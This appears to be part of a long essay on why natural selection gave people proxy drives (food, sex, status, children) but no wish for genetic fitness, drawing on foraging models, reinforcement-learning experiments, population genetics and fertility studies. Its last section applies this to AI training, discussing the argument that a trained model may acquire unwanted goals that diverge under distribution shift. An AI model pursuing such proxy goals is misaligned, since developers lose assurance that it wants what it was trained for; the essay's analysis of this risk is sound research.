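In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990), the anthropologist Donald Symons similarly compared a mind built around the single rule of maximising offspring to a chess program that contained only the rule "win". Chess programs can in fact learn a great deal from this rule, but they need plentiful feedback, which people lack. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero, given the rules of chess, reached superhuman strength by playing tens of millions of games against itself.

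These arguments count against a mind whose only goal is fitness, but they don't show that a fitness goal would be useless to someone who also had ordinary drives. Cosmides and Tooby allow that some general mechanisms may exist among the specialised ones. *The evolution of domain-general mechanisms in intelligence and learning* replies to their position by arguing that general learning can itself achieve evolutionary goals, by linking new cues in the environment with outcomes.

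### People who may pursue fitness without knowing it

Darwinian anthropologists, whose approach Tooby and Cosmides criticised, thought that people came much nearer to maximising fitness than Symons did. In *Epigenetic Rules and Darwinian Algorithms* (1990), the biologist Richard Alexander argued that selection may have given people a general ability to weigh reproductive costs and benefits by imagining how events might turn out. They need not realise that these outcomes affect their reproduction, and the goals they seek may be several steps away from it. For example, a man may want a good reputation while sincerely denying that he cares about having descendants. A good reputation tends to bring power, which tends to bring wealth, which gives him the means to raise children.

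William Irons, another member of this school, proposed that people strive for whatever their culture counts as success, and that this success usually helps them reproduce. He found that richer men among the Yomut Turkmen of northern Iran had more surviving children. Paul Turke, whom Symons quotes, gave the central role to consciousness. In his view, consciousness combines information from more specialised mechanisms and lets people imagine outcomes, so they can deal with the new social conditions that culture keeps producing.

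Symons shared Tooby and Cosmides's objection that such findings reveal little about how the mind works. People who step out of the way of trucks probably have more children than people who don't, but we would learn nothing about how people see trucks coming by comparing their family sizes. He also described the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, who had recently acquired tobacco and cannabis. About half of the men and a third of the women smoked, which greatly harmed their health. To get enough to smoke for 12 hours, some walked four and a half hours to a village, worked there for two hours and walked back the same day. Men who smoked were poorer, and poorer men found it harder to get wives. Symons saw no reason to expect this behaviour to serve fitness, since the drugs act on brain chemistry that evolved without them.

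An Efe man who wanted fitness and understood these harms would have given up smoking, so here an explicit goal could have left him more descendants. But cases like this depend on something new that exploits an old drive, and selection could not have prepared people for tobacco before they had it.

Alexander's view also implies that an explicit fitness goal would have changed few decisions in ordinary conditions, since wanting a good reputation would already have led people to roughly the right ones. It may also have done social harm. Symons reports that adaptivists, his name for this school, denied that people consciously strive for fitness and argued that people maximise it better when they are unaware of it. One plausible reason is that a man who sees his wife and friends only as means to descendants will find it hard to keep them.

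### An appetite that makes up for ignorance

The economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) used a mathematical model to study this question in *Information, evolution and utility*. They asked why people care about anything besides successful descendants if descendants are all that counts in evolution.

In the model, a woman can accept or refuse a chance to eat. If she accepts, she survives and reproduces with probability *p*, and if she refuses, with probability *q*. She doesn't know these probabilities. She gets a signal about each, such as signs of drought or of a jealous rival guarding the food, and uses the same rule to turn both signals into estimates. Reproducing is worth 1 to her. Eating is worth an additional amount *y*, whatever happens afterwards. She therefore eats if

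*y* + her estimate of *p* > her estimate of *q*.

If *y* is 0, she eats only to reproduce, which makes her the model's fitness maximiser. If *y* is positive, she also likes food.

The best value of *y* is 0 if she interprets her signals correctly, because any liking for food would sometimes make her eat when she shouldn't. If she misreads them, the best value is nearly always different from 0, and is whatever makes her indifferent exactly when eating and refusing really are equally good. A liking for food therefore corrects her errors in close decisions, the only ones it can change, rather than measuring how valuable food is on average.

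One of their examples shows what a liking for food can be worth. Let *p* be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and suppose the woman perceives it correctly. The true value of *q* is always one-third, but her signal about it is pure noise, also equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. Samuelson and Swinkels calculate that the best value of *y* is one-third. Their assumptions also determine how often each kind of person succeeds:

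| What she wants and knows | Chance of reproducing |
|---|---|
| Wants only to reproduce, misjudges *q* | 50.0% |
| Wants only to eat | 50.0% |
| Wants to reproduce and also likes food, misjudges *q* | 52.5% |
| Wants only to reproduce, knows *q* | 55.6% |

Adding the liking for food to the wish to reproduce raises success by nearly 5 per cent, a very large selective advantage. But the woman who knows the true value of *q* does best of all, and she gains nothing from a liking for food.

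Evolving such knowledge would have been far harder than evolving a taste. Some people like carrots a little more than others do, and those whose taste suits their needs leave more children, however complicated the chemistry is. Being born knowing how vitamin A affects the body would have required many coordinated changes to the brain. Samuelson and Swinkels note that a fairly complete description of basic grammar fits in a couple of dozen pages, while even our rudimentary knowledge of nutrition would fill thousands and would probably still guide us less well than our tastes do. They also cite a 2001 model by Arthur Robson in which people must learn which foods are best in an unfamiliar place. People have too few descendants to learn this from how many they leave, whereas someone who likes certain nutrients gets feedback at every meal.

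Inborn fears can make up for ignorance in the same way. Suppose a swamp contains poisonous snakes and one crossing in 1,000 ends in a fatal bite, while the other 999 give no sign of danger. A man who crosses it daily has a 31 per cent chance of dying within a year, and until then he would conclude from experience that the swamp is safe. Now suppose a poisonous mushroom kills two in 1,000 of the people who eat it and makes the rest ill. It is twice as deadly each time, but nearly everyone who tries it learns to avoid it. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why many people fear snakes, even ones they know to be harmless, and few fear mushrooms.

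The model explains why people like food for its own sake, but not why they lack a wish for fitness. Its best design for an ill-informed person includes both the wish to reproduce and the liking for food. The model also assumes that people recognise reproductive success as something to want and can estimate, however badly, how a meal affects it. If ancestral people could do neither, they could not have had the wish to reproduce that the model describes.

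### Artificial foragers that eat more by wanting something else

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) studied a similar question in computer experiments with learning agents, described in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns to choose those that bring the most reward, which is a number it receives. The researchers separated this reward from fitness, a score they gave to the agent's whole lifetime, and searched for the reward that produced the highest average fitness. Fitness itself was one of the candidates, so the best reward could not do worse than that, and the aim was to see whether another reward would do better.

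In one experiment, the agent forages in a grid of nine squares, arranged as three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and the agent can't see it from any other square. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent's fitness is the number of worms it eats in 10,000 steps. It learns a model of the grid and plans with it, but it treats its present surroundings as all it needs to know, so it ignores where it has just been.

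The candidate rewards had two parts. One was for eating. The other was for taking an action the agent had not taken recently in the same square. This second part equalled 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is the number of steps since the agent last took that action there, so it rose from 0 for an immediate repeat to 0.9 after ten steps. The results are averages over 200 runs.

| What the agent gets reward for | Worms eaten |
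|---|---|
| Eating only, the same as fitness | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so it moves at random | 60.5 |
| Eating (weight 0.147) and actions not tried recently (weight 0.989) | 408.7 |

The agent that pursued fitness alone did far worse than one that wandered at random. Its model kept predicting food where it had found food before, so it got stuck and stopped searching. The most successful agent had the same faulty model, but its curiosity kept it moving through the corridors, and its smaller reward for eating made sure it ate the worms it found.

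The size of the difference depends on how limited this agent was. An agent that remembered where it had just eaten and checked the nearest other corridor first would need slightly less than nine steps per worm. Rewarded only for eating, it would eat about 1,150 worms in a lifetime, nearly three times as many as the curious agent. Curiosity made up for the agent's lack of memory, much as the liking for food made up for a poor estimate of *q*.

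In another of their experiments, about something like play, the agent had to find two boxes and open them to get food. In one version, the boxes held no food for the first half of its life. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 rewards, and the most successful one encouraged the agent to open boxes even when they were empty. By the time food appeared, the agent had learned to find and open them. An agent rewarded only for fitness got no such practice. Singh and colleagues accept that a simple fitness reward would be enough for an agent that lived long enough in a stable environment and could learn the best behaviour there.

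In both experiments, fitness consisted of eating, which the agent could detect at once. A hunter-gatherer had no such signal for the spread of her genes, so a reward for fitness would have taught her even less than it taught the agents. Still, as in the economists' model, a mixture of motives worked best, and the best rewards always included something for eating.

### Drives came before planning

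Selection also had to start from the animals that already existed. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky argues that evolutionary history explains much of what people want. For millions of years before anyone could plan far ahead, animals pursued proxies for fitness such as tasty food, which they could learn to find without foreseeing how it would help them breed.

When human ancestors became able to reason about distant consequences, they used that ability to get the things they already liked. Yudkowsky calls this a fairly simple addition to the brain. An engineer who had just invented a planning system might have removed the old rewards, given the planner the single goal of fitness, and listed fatty food and sex as things that usually help. Selection can't make such a change all at once, because each step has to work in a living animal. A mutation that weakened hunger before its carriers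 could reason reliably about food would have killed them. He compares this to the human retina, whose wiring sits in front of the cells that detect light, an arrangement no engineer would choose.

This explains well why hunger and lust survived, but it explains less well why no wish for fitness joined them. Selection could have added a new drive without removing the old ones. A wish for fitness could have begun as a faint preference that settled close decisions, then grown stronger if it helped. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that selection can easily make small adjustments to how much people like something. The difficulty of redesigning a working brain therefore rules out a quick change to a pure fitness maximiser, but not a mixture of the old drives and a wish for fitness.

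### Could a pure fitness planner work?

Yudkowsky thinks that a being whose only goal is reproduction is possible in principle. Some people object that it would starve without a separate desire to eat. He replies that it would eat if it knew that without food it would starve and so fail to reproduce. It would likewise investigate its surroundings if it knew that its ancestors had benefited from doing so. Symons, by contrast, wrote that a general rule of maximising offspring "is precisely what cannot exist" in a mind.

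They disagree mainly because Yudkowsky gives his planner far more knowledge. It is born knowing, as facts it can reason about, the information that its ancestors' drives represent. His argument is sound for such a being, and Samuelson and Swinkels support it by showing that a person who fully understands how the world works does best by caring only about descendants.

A human baby can't figure out which actions would increase its genetic fitness. *Risks from Learned Optimization* illustrates the difficulty with a stubbed toe. If people cared only about genetic fitness, a child who stubbed a toe would have to work out how such injuries might affect its future offspring before it had any reason to avoid them. Pain gives real children a reason to avoid them without that reasoning.

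A planner could save effort by remembering its conclusions. Once it had decided that injuries are bad for its descendants, it could avoid them without repeating the reasoning. It would then live by a stored list of things to seek and avoid, much as people do, except that it would drop anything it believed no longer served its fitness. The whole advantage of wanting fitness comes from these revisions, and they help only when the beliefs behind them are right. The observer who needed hundreds of families to detect a 10 per cent difference would often have dropped the wrong things.

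Yudkowsky acknowledges this problem. He says that an agent trying to maximise its fitness "would fall flat on its face" without knowing the full range of causes of reproductive success, which biologists have begun to understand only in the past century. His claim holds for a being with knowledge that no ancestral human had. He guesses that a billion more years of selection might produce such a being.

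### How long a wish for fitness would take to spread

A rough calculation shows how much depends on good judgement. Suppose that a gene variant adds a wish for fitness to a person's ordinary drives, and that one carrier in ten overrides a drive because of it at some point in life. If they are right to do so, they have 10 per cent more descendants, and if they are wrong, 10 per cent fewer. When a fraction *a* of these decisions are right, the variant's selection coefficient is

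*s* = 0.1 × 0.1 × (2*a* − 1).

If every decision is right, *s* is 0.01. If 55 per cent are right, *s* is 0.001, and if fewer than half are right, wanting fitness is harmful.

Population genetics supplies the rest. A new variant starts as a single copy, and most such variants disappear by chance even when they are useful. If one copy gives an advantage of *s*, the variant has a probability of about 2*s* of eventually spreading to everyone. If it does, this takes about

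(2/*s*) × ln(2*N*ₑ) generations,

where *N*ₑ is the effective population size. With *N*ₑ at 10,000, ln(20,000) is 9.9. A variant with no effect spreads to everyone with a probability of 1 in 20,000, in about 4*N*ₑ generations. The years assume 25 to a generation.

| Overriding decisions that are right | *s* | Chance that a new variant takes over | Generations if it does | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
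| 100% | 0.01 | 2% | 1,980 | 50,000 |
| 55% | 0.001 | 0.2% | 19,800 | 500,000 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.005% | 40,000 | 1 million |
| 45% | −0.001 | Practically none | – | – |

Suitable variants also have to arise. If a variant gives a 1% reproductive advantage (*s* = 0.01), it must arise about 50 times, on average, before it spreads through the population. Suppose only a change at one particular base produces the variant, and each copy of that base has a 1 in 100 million chance of mutating per generation. A population with 20,000 copies then produces the variant about once in 5,000 generations, so the average wait is 250,000 generations, or more than 6 million years. If a change at any of 1,000 bases has the same effect, the wait falls to 250 generations. Many different mutations can probably make an existing drive a little stronger or weaker, so selection can adjust drives quickly. A new motive attached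 to an abstract concept probably has far fewer ways to arise.

### Three meanings of weak selection

People who say that selection for a fitness goal was too weak may mean that the goal gave no advantage at all. If ancestral people had no concept of fitness, a variant for wanting it would not have changed their behaviour, so *s* was zero. The weak-selection explanation is then the same as the missing-concept explanation. If they had the concept but could not judge which actions served it, *s* was close to zero or negative, and they would have needed better knowledge of the world before the goal could spread.

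They may instead mean that the advantage was real but small. An *s* of 0.001 is 20 times the threshold of 0.00005 below which chance outweighs selection, so a variant with that advantage could spread, although 499 in 500 such variants would be lost. This version differs most clearly from the other explanations because it assumes that people had the concept and used it with some success. It also implies that slightly better judgement could have changed the outcome. In the example above, raising the share of correct decisions from 55 to 60 per cent doubles *s* and halves the time the variant needs to spread.

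Or they may mean that there has been too little time, which is clearly true for the modern concept of fitness. Even with a 1 per cent advantage, a variant would need about 2,000 generations to reach everybody in the ancestral population of 10,000, and people have had the concept for only a few. For today's population of 8 billion, the formula gives about 4,700 generations, or nearly 120,000 years.

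Lack of time explains the limited strength of the wish for grandchildren much less well. People have probably understood what a grandchild is for as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed, about 12,000 generations. By the same formula, a variant with an advantage of 0.17 per cent could have spread through the ancestral population in that time. If a stronger wish for grandchildren had given a much larger advantage than that, and suitable variants had kept arising, selection should have made the wish stronger than it is. Either the variants were rare, or a stronger wish brought few extra grandchildren.

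## How much of the gap is due to a changed environment?

If human drives tracked fitness well until the environment changed, women living in older conditions should have close to the number of births that leaves the most surviving children. Anthropologists can check this prediction. More births don't always mean more descendants, because siblings compete for milk, food and attention, so each extra child may lower the others' chances of survival. At some number of births, one more would not increase how many children survive.

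### Births among foragers and farmers

The best-known test concerns the !Kung, foragers of the Kalahari desert. !Kung women typically went about four years between births, and the anthropologist Nicholas Blurton Jones asked whether they would have raised more children by having them faster. A !Kung mother walked long distances to gather nuts and other plants, then carried home the food and any child too young to walk that far. With births two years apart, she would often have had two children to carry, as well as food for a larger family. Blurton Jones calculated how the load grew as the interval shortened, and tested his model on birth histories that the demographer Nancy Howell had collected in the late 1960s. He estimated that women had the most surviving children with an interval of about four years, which matched their usual spacing.

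Pennington and Harpending (1988) challenged this result in *Fitness and fertility among Kalahari !Kung*. They found no relationship between the number of children a !Kung woman had and those children's chances of survival. If so, women with more births ended up with more surviving children, and the average of about 4.7 births that Howell recorded was too low to maximise fitness. But healthy, well-fed mothers may have more births and also lose fewer children, which would hide any harm that extra births do within a family.

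Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado reached a similar conclusion about the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, after reconstructing births and deaths from interviews. Ache women who lived in the forest had about eight births on average. Those with more births generally had more surviving children, and Hill and Hurtado found no clear point within the usual range at which another birth stopped increasing the number who survived.

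The Dogon, millet farmers in Mali, fit the prediction much better. Beverly Strassmann and Brenda Gillespie estimated that a Dogon woman would have the most children survive to age ten, about 4.1, if she gave birth 10.5 times. *Cooperation and Competition in a Cliff-Dwelling People* gives the most common number of births as 10. Strassmann and Gillespie reported that 83 per cent of the women were at the optimum, but the test was easy to pass. The expected number of survivors hardly differed between 7 and 13 births, so they counted every woman in that range.

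Lawson, Alvergne and Gibson (2012), in *The life-history trade-off between fertility and child survival*, used a far larger sample of 101,195 mothers in 27 African countries. They compared each mother's number of births with the chance that her recent children reached age five, adjusting for wealth, education, height and other factors. Across the sample, 5.9 children survived for every one that died. Each additional birth lowered the odds of survival for every child in the family by 14 per cent.

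A rough calculation starts with a mother of six whose children survive at the average odds of 5.9 to 1, and multiplies those odds by 0.86 for each further birth.

| Births | Chance that each child reaches five | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 86% | 5.1 |
| 8 | 81% | 6.5 |
| 10 | 76% | 7.6 |
| 13 | 67% | 8.7 |
| 16 | 57% | 9.1 |
| 20 | 42% | 8.3 |

The number of births that would leave a woman with the most surviving children is about 16. For Mali, where child mortality was highest, Lawson and colleagues calculate about 14 for tall, wealthy, educated women in towns and about 19 for short, poor, uneducated women in the countryside. Actual fertility in the 27 countries ranged from 3.3 births per woman in Namibia and Zimbabwe to 7.3 in Niger.

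Sixteen births is not a realistic target. Fewer than 5 per cent of the mothers had more than ten, so the bottom of the table extrapolates well beyond the evidence. To reach 16, a woman would have to give birth every 19 months for 25 years, and Lawson and colleagues found that closely spaced children survive less often. They also had no data on mothers who had died in childbirth, and they did not follow children past the age of five. They conclude that harms they could not measure must limit family size, perhaps including the strain of pregnancy on a mother's body.

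| People | Best for fitness, by the researchers' estimate | Observed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| !Kung, Blurton Jones | About four years between births | About four years | Close to the optimum |
| !Kung, Pennington and Harpending | More births than women had | About 4.7 births | Below it |
| Ache, Hill and Hurtado | More births than women had | About 8 births | Below it |
| Dogon, Strassmann and Gillespie | 10.5 births | 10 births (commonest number) | Close to it |
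| 27 African countries, Lawson and colleagues | About 14 to 19 births in Mali | 3.3 to 7.3 births by country | Far below it |

The prediction therefore has mixed support. The shortfalls may mean that women in these societies had fewer children than would have maximised their fitness, or that researchers have not counted every way another birth can lower fitness. Data on later generations would help, since a child who survives but never marries adds nothing to fitness. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* used Finnish church registers from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, which cover three generations, and found evidence that having more children somewhat reduced how well those children did. None of these societies perfectly matches ancestral conditions, either. Many women in the African surveys had been to school, and 18 per cent of married women in the region used modern contraceptives.

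Even a perfect match would be weak evidence of what women wanted. !Kung mothers breastfed for several years, often many times a day. Frequent breastfeeding suppresses ovulation, so a woman could have births four years apart without planning to.

### Small families in rich countries

The shortfall is easier to establish in rich countries, because almost all children survive there. Among the African mothers with secondary education, each further birth cut a child's odds of survival by 20 per cent, the steepest effect of education that Lawson and colleagues report. If 400 Swedish children live for every one that dies, the same cut would lower a Swedish child's chance of survival from 99.75 to 99.69 per cent. Having another child would therefore barely reduce the early survival of a couple's children.

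Some theorists have argued that parents who have only two children might end up with more grandchildren or great-grandchildren, because they can give each child a better education and more wealth. Hillard Kaplan and his colleagues tested part of this idea in 1995 with data on 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Men from larger families had less education and lower incomes, but men who had more children also had more grandchildren, and the number of grandchildren did not peak at an intermediate number of children.

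In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) traced 13,672 people born at the university hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and all their registered descendants up to 2009. The original group had 1.7 children on average, or 2.3 excluding those who had none.

Goodman and colleagues estimated each person's long-term fitness from their living descendants. They multiplied the number of further children each descendant could expect to have by that descendant's relatedness to the original person, then added up the results. For example, a granddaughter who could expect two more children added 1/4 × 2 = 0.5. Total fitness rose in a nearly straight line with the number of children a person had, without levelling off in the largest families. This was true in families of both higher and lower social position.

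Small families did bring social success. People who grew up with at most one sibling had better school marks, were more likely to go to university and earned more than people from families of seven or more children. The benefits were largest in families that were already well off, and traces of them lasted into the great-grandchildren's generation. But these advantages did not produce more descendants. Goodman and colleagues infer that behaviour which promotes social success now conflicts with behaviour which promotes genetic success.

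Parents were not assigned family sizes at random, so some of the Swedish pattern may reflect other differences between families. Still, the delayed-payoff theory predicts that long-term fitness peaks at an intermediate family size, and neither study found such a peak. The Swedish data also justify the usual practice of estimating fitness from a person's number of children, which had a correlation of 0.84 with long-term fitness. The number of grandchildren had a correlation of 0.97.

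Much of the gap opened because people became able to raise more children to adulthood but did not do so. A !Kung woman with 4.7 births might have seen two or three of her children reach adulthood, while a Swedish woman with as many births would have seen nearly all of them do so. Swedish women had 1.7 births, so they raised about three fewer children than they would have with 4.7, but nearly as many as the !Kung did.

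### Why wealth stopped turning into children

Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) explain in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* how extra wealth raises fertility among foragers, whose wealth is mostly food. When a hunter brings home more meat, his wife is better nourished, ovulates sooner after a birth and has her next child earlier. More income therefore leads to more descendants without any decision on her part. Foragers also need years of practice to hunt and gather well, so people evolved to notice how much a child gains from learning and to invest accordingly.

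A woman in a rich country already eats enough, so doubling her household's income doesn't affect her reproductive hormones the way more food would affect an underfed woman's. But parents still tend to invest in their children's skills, and modern employers pay well for education. Parents therefore have fewer children and spend more on each, and they postpone having children while they finish their own training. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* adds that children in modern economies no longer offset the cost of raising them by working, and that parents have fewer relatives nearby to help with childcare.

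Kaplan and colleagues also point out that many people have fewer children than they want. They wait until they have a career and a suitable partner, by which time it is harder to conceive. Part of the gap is therefore not due to motives, since a person who wanted three children and had one has fallen short of their own goal.

This account fits the Swedish findings well. In ancestral conditions, a family that gained status and skills usually gained descendants too, so a drive for status and skills was a good proxy for fitness. The same drive now leads people to have fewer descendants, each with a better chance of going to university.

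### Contraception and what came before it

For most of human history, the desire for sex led to births unless something else intervened. Contraception breaks that link. According to standard estimates, about 85 in 100 couples who have regular sex without contraception conceive within a year. For women with a contraceptive implant, the figure is about 1 in 1,000, so a couple relying on one can have sex as often as they like for 20 years with about a 2 per cent chance of conceiving.

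*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* discusses this idea under the name "adaptive lag". People did not need to evolve the ability to choose their family size well, because sex led to children anyway. Contraception then let people choose how many children to have, but they had no evolved tendency to choose the number that would best spread their genes.

Modern contraception cannot have started the decline in fertility. Kaplan and colleagues note that fertility began to fall in France at the beginning of the nineteenth century and in most of the rest of Europe between 1880 and 1920, but the pill came on the market only in 1960. Earlier couples relied on withdrawal, abstinence, crude condoms and abortion. Contraception makes it much easier to have a small family, but its availability isn't enough to cause a decline, because people first need a reason to want a small family. Cheap hormonal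 contraceptives reached the Dogon in 2010, but *Cooperation and Competition in a Cliff-Dwelling People* reports that nobody in rural areas wanted them.

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Sotala disputes the idea that selection made people want sex and that contraception then separated sex from having babies. The Ayoreo infanticides show that parents could limit their families without contraception, so a desire for sex could never have been enough. On his account, selection gave people a way of weighing children against other things, with results that depend on circumstances. Farmers, for whom children are an asset, have many, while foragers, for whom they are a burden, have few. He cites Robin Hanson's suggestion that wealth is returning people to the habits of foragers. If Hanson is right, modern families are small because people are responding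 to similar conditions as foragers did.

The evidence on births fits this only loosely. The !Kung had fewer children than the Dogon, as Sotala would expect, but the Ache were also foragers and had about eight. No foragers in these studies had close to 1.7 children.

Limiting family size may also have increased foragers' fitness in a way that it doesn't for modern parents. Suppose that in a bad season a mother has a two-year-old with an 80 per cent chance of surviving if she has no other infant to feed. If she also keeps a newborn, the older child's chance falls to 40 per cent and the newborn's is 30 per cent. She can expect 0.7 surviving children if she keeps both and 0.8 if she abandons the newborn. With somewhat more food, keeping both would be better for her fitness, and we don't know how often real parents judged this correctly. But Swedish parents in the twentieth century did not need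 to forgo another child to keep an existing one alive.

Sotala may be right that human desires have hardly changed. But the same balance of desires that may have kept a forager near the number of children that maximised her genetic fitness now leaves a Swede with far fewer than would maximise hers.

### Is selection closing the gap?

If people who have more children pass on whatever made them do so, later generations should have more children too. How quickly this happens depends on the heritability of fertility, which is the share of the differences between people in their number of children that comes from differences in their genes. Breeders use a simple formula:

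change per generation = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is the difference between the average parent of the next generation, counting each parent once per child, and the average person. Suppose people have 1.8 children on average with a variance of 1.8, which is roughly realistic for a rich country. A person with four children counts four times and a childless person not at all, so the weighted average is 1.8 + 1.8/1.8 = 2.8 children, and the selection differential is 2.8 − 1.8 = 1 child.

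Studies that compare the DNA of unrelated people put the heritability of fertility at about 10 per cent, while some twin studies give several times as much. If heritability is 10 per cent, average fertility would rise by 0.1 children per generation and take three generations to get from 1.8 to 2.1, the number needed to keep a population steady. If it is 30 per cent, the same rise would take one generation.

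Jason Collins and Lionel Page built this effect into population forecasts in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future* (2019). The United Nations assumes that fertility in countries where families are already small will settle around a long-term level. Collins and Page instead treated fertility as partly heritable, so children of large families tended to have large families themselves and made up a growing share of the population. As a result, their forecast showed fertility rising over time and a larger world population than the United Nations projected.

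Their reasoning is sound if everything else stays the same, but so far other things have changed fertility much faster than selection would. Fertility in Sweden fell from nearly 2 children per woman in 2010 to about 1.4 in 2024. At a heritability of 10 per cent, selection would take five or six generations to raise fertility by as much as it fell in that half a generation.

Which genes lead to large families may also depend on conditions. In Goodman and colleagues' sample, people who grew up in families of seven or more had only 0.05 standard deviations more children than people from families of one or two, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. This is partly because more of them died early, and Goodman and colleagues had adjusted for social position and several other factors. But whatever led parents to have large families around 1920 seems to have had little effect on how many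 children their own children had a generation later, after average family size had nearly halved. A forecast that assumes fertility is steadily inherited needs those influences to stay the same for several generations.

### Selection for children without selection for fitness

Geneticists can also look at which traits go with having more children today. Goodman and colleagues cite earlier work that found selection favours having a first child younger in both traditional and modern populations. One American study found that selection also favours shorter women with lower cholesterol and blood pressure.

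Having children earlier does not always help spread a person's genes. Descendants of poorer Swedish families had their first children up to a year and a half sooner than descendants of richer ones, but did not have clearly larger families. Shorter generations spread a person's genes faster in a growing population, but in a shrinking one, where each generation is smaller than the last, they end a lineage sooner unless the people who start early also have more children in total.

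In a 2022 study of DNA from about 400,000 British people, David Hugh-Jones and Abdel Abdellaoui calculated 33 polygenic scores, each of which adds up the small effects of many gene variants to predict a trait. Scores that predicted more education, higher earnings and better health also predicted fewer children. The pattern was strongest among poorer people and those who became parents young, and it reversed among people who had their first child late. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui's explanation is that people who could earn more lose more income by staying at home with a baby.

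A gene variant can raise fertility today by making people leave school sooner, take more risks, forget their pills or feel a strong longing for a baby. None of these traits is a wish to spread one's genes, though the longing for a baby comes closest, and contraception may have made selection for it much stronger. Before reliable contraception, a woman who wanted two children and a woman who wanted eight might both have had five or six, so selection would have favoured the stronger wish only weakly. Now the woman who wants two can stop at two. People's wish for descendants may be weak partly because it used to make less difference to how many children they had.

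Suppose a variant makes people want children slightly more and raises their average number of children from 1.8 to 1.9. Its selection coefficient is 0.1/1.8, or about 0.056, which is more than five times the best-case coefficient calculated earlier for a wish for fitness. Even in that best case, the wish for fitness would have needed some 50,000 years to spread through the ancestral population. Acting on the wish for a baby also takes no special knowledge, since a woman only needs to stop using contraception.

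If selection continued in this direction, it could eventually produce people who want six children and are miserable with two. They would have high fitness under present conditions but would still be pursuing a proxy. Many who could not conceive would happily adopt, and few would donate eggs or sperm to strangers if they never met the child. If someone then invented an artificial baby that satisfied their desire for children, the gap could open again.

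### The difference in motives came first

A fitness maximiser and an adaptation executer might have behaved almost identically in the Kalahari. Both would have gathered food, had children about four years apart and protected them. Their behaviour would differ clearly only if they moved to somewhere like Uppsala and learned what biologists know. The fitness maximiser would see that food and medicine were plentiful, have as many children as she could and perhaps look into donating eggs, while the adaptation executer would enjoy the food, worry about school places and have two children.

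The move from one place to the other accounts for most of the difference in how many descendants they had, but the difference in what they wanted already existed in the Kalahari, where it had few consequences. AI researchers face the same problem under distribution shift, when a system that behaved well in training meets new conditions.

A changed environment can explain why the gap is now so large, although the evidence from Africa is consistent with some gap before the change if the unmeasured downsides of childbearing turn out to be small. It cannot explain why selection produced drives for food, sex, status and children but no wish for fitness that would have kept working when conditions changed. That requires explanations that apply to the ancestral environment itself, above all the lack of a concept of fitness and how little our ancestors would have gained by trying to pursue it.

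## What does each explanation predict for trained AI systems?

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, they start with random weights and train the network to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document, whether the speaker is a kind doctor or a con man. In fine-tuning, they adjust the same weights towards behaviour they want, such as helpful and honest answers. They may give the model good answers to copy, or they may use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from people, automatic tests, or a reward model, which is a second network trained to predict people's ratings.

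Both stages use gradient descent. Let *L* be the loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the desired output. For each weight *w*, the computer calculates how fast *L* would change if *w* rose slightly, written ∂*L*/∂*w*, and then moves *w* a small step the other way:

new *w* = *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *η* sets the size of the step. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights, and each one gets its own correction.

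In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares use natural selection as a precedent for AI training and conclude that we should not expect a model to want what its developers train it for.

### Training without a genome in between

If people lack a fitness goal because the genome was too small, they are a weak precedent for trained AI systems. A network with 100 billion weights at 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10¹² bits, about 270 times as many as the human genome. More importantly, training sets those weights directly, whereas selection sets only the genome, and the brain then learns for decades. Yudkowsky himself pointed to the size of the information bottleneck when someone asked him how selection and training differ.

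Pope calculates that if a brain makes two updates a second over a 20-year generation, it makes about 1.2 billion updates for every step of selection. AI developers have tried training on two levels, with an outer search that adjusts how an inner one learns, but never with so large a gap between the levels. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times as much computing on the inner level as on the outer, and later researchers got about the same results with almost no inner-level computing.

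Byrnes redraws the comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, using a program that learns to play PacMan.

| In people | Usual comparison | Byrnes's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Engineers writing code |
| Genome | No clear counterpart | The code for training and running the program |
| Learning during life | Learning during use, if any | Gradient descent |
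| Adult | Trained program | Trained program |

In his version, the human precedent for training is what a person learns to want from her inborn rewards. This precedent is more encouraging, because people rewarded by sweetness do come to like sweet things. Developers also have an advantage over parents because they choose what to reward. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* points out that a person's brain can reward her for humiliating someone or getting away with a lie, and nobody can turn those rewards off.

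Selection and gradient descent are similar methods of search. If you make many tiny random changes to a network and keep the ones that help, the average step points in roughly the same direction as the gradient. Some writers call the two equivalent in the limit of infinitely small mutations and infinitely many samples. Others object that the random noise and step sizes differ, and that a real population would split into separate lineages. Even if the equivalence holds, it describes a search that changes the thing it scores, and leaves out the lifetime of learning that comes between genes and motives.

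Still, setting a network's weights directly does not set its values directly. A network has no separate module for values that developers could adjust. Gradient descent changes whichever weights lower the loss, and many different changes would lower it. A large network also has plenty of room for unwanted goals, and can hold many habits that happened to suit its training as easily as one general aim. Ample capacity therefore removes an obstacle to the intended goal but does not make it more likely than other goals.

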